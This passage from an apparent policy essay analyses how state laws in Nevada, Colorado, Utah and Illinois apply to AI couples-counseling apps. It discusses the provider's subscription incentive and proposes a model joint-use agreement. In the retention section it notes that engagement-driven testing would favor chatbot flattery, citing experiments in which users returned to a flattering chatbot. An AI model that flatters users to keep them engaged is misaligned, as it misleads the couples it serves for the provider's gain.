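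That argument is riskier in Nevada. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) expressly includes marriage and family therapy in the care that AI may not provide. But its general definition refers to mental illnesses and emotional or behavioral disorders, and its product ban covers only AI "specifically programmed" for such care. The law therefore probably prohibits an AI marriage counselor but not a general chatbot that someone asks about their marriage.

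Colorado's act exempts coaching, journaling and similar tools that don't diagnose or treat disorders and clearly state that they are no substitute for clinical care. The act forbids companies from suggesting that an AI keeps information as confidential as a therapist would, a promise that could mislead a partner with a secret. But a couples coaching app that met the exemption's conditions would apparently be exempt from that rule too, leaving only general consumer law to stop it from making the promise.

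A well-designed product could still break Utah's law. Under Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), the supplier of a mental health chatbot may not share a user's input with "any third party". Suppose the system delivers a message to a husband after his wife approves it in her private channel. If he counts as a third party, the company may have broken the law by doing what she asked, because none of the exceptions covers a message to a spouse. The company could reply that he is another user of the same product. The chapter doesn't define "third party", probably because its drafters were thinking of data brokers rather than spouses.

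Illinois requires consent to AI in therapy to be "freely given" and "voluntary". Colorado's definition of consent rules out deception but contains neither term, so it doesn't directly cover a partner who agrees under pressure. Neither state accepts agreement to broad terms of use as consent. Both definitions apply to therapists' use of AI, so a company that sells directly to couples doesn't have to meet them.

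### The provider's interest in engagement

A company that charges $20 a month earns $40 from a couple who settle their dispute in two months and $240 from a couple who still need its help after a year. Therapists are paid by the session, so they have a similar conflict of interest. CAMFT tells them not to continue treatment solely for financial gain (1.8), and to continue only while clients are clearly benefiting (3.8). But a busy therapist can replace a couple who leave with one from the waiting list. Software can serve any number of couples, so the company loses income whenever one leaves.

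The conflict between keeping subscribers and protecting couples can affect a product without anyone intending it. Suppose a company gives 1,000 couples a version that ends joint work when one partner seems afraid, and gives another 1,000 a version that doesn't. Without the safeguard, 600 couples are still subscribed after six months. With it, the product ends joint work with 50 couples, 30 of whom would otherwise have stayed, so 570 remain. A product team that compares 57% retention with 60% may conclude that the safeguard is a mistake. Judging versions by retention would also favor flattery, since people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more inclined to return to the chatbot that flattered them.

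Utah's law removes one temptation by barring companies from using what people tell a mental health chatbot to target most advertising, but it doesn't affect subscriptions. A company could exclude from its retention figures any couples whose joint work it ended, and leave the decision to end joint work to people whose pay doesn't depend on those figures. Employing therapists may help a little. AAMFT and CAMFT both expect members to tell an employer when its demands conflict with their code and to take reasonable steps to resolve the conflict, though the employer can still overrule them.

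### A model agreement

Before using a joint AI system, both partners could accept a one-page agreement, separate from the company's terms of use. The version below is for a system where each partner has an account with a private channel and both share a conversation.

| Clause | What software can enforce | What remains a promise |
|---|---|---|
| **Whom it serves.** The AI works for both of us equally. | Both accounts have the same permissions | Fair advice, which the company can test but not guarantee |
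| **What it is.** This is an AI, not a therapist or lawyer. A court may order someone to hand over what we write. | Both see this notice before starting | That they read and understand it |
| **Joining.** Each of us decides alone, after at least a day. | Separate accounts and a one-day wait | That nobody was pressured |
| **Private messages.** The AI passes on a private message only if its writer approves the exact words. | It keeps private messages out of what the model reads when it answers the other partner | That neither of us looks at the other's phone |
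| **Decisions.** The AI won't tell us to separate or stay together. | A filter blocks most direct recommendations | That its questions don't push us either way |
| **Changes.** The AI asks us both again before it uses new information or takes on a new purpose. | It can't open email or files until both accept | That it notices when a talk about chores becomes a talk about divorce |
| **Leaving.** Either of us can stop at any time without giving a reason. We both keep a copy. | The shared conversation closes to new messages | That the other partner accepts it calmly |
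| **Safety.** We each have a private check-in before and after every session. The AI may end joint work without explaining why. | The check-ins take place for every couple | That the AI recognizes danger |
| **Other uses.** We won't give each other's words to another AI. | Almost nothing, since anyone can copy text | All of it |
| **The company.** It won't sell what we write or reward staff for keeping us here. A named person answers complaints within two weeks. | A deadline reminder for complaints | Nearly all of it, though an outside auditor can check |

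Software is good at controlling who can read, join and leave, but it can't detect whether somebody joined freely. So the one-day wait may be more useful than another paragraph about voluntary consent. It gives the husband from Sunday night time to sober up, ask what his wife has already told the AI, and perhaps suggest a human mediator instead.

The clause on private messages needs the most careful explanation. A wife who accepts it should understand that the AI might have information about her husband that it will never give her, even if it affects her health. Some people will refuse these terms, so the company should show them the clause before they type anything.

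The company can also change the software later, including the parts that enforce the agreement. It should therefore promise in writing not to change any clause for existing couples unless both partners accept the new wording. If it breaks that promise, the couple at least have something specific to show a court or a state attorney general.
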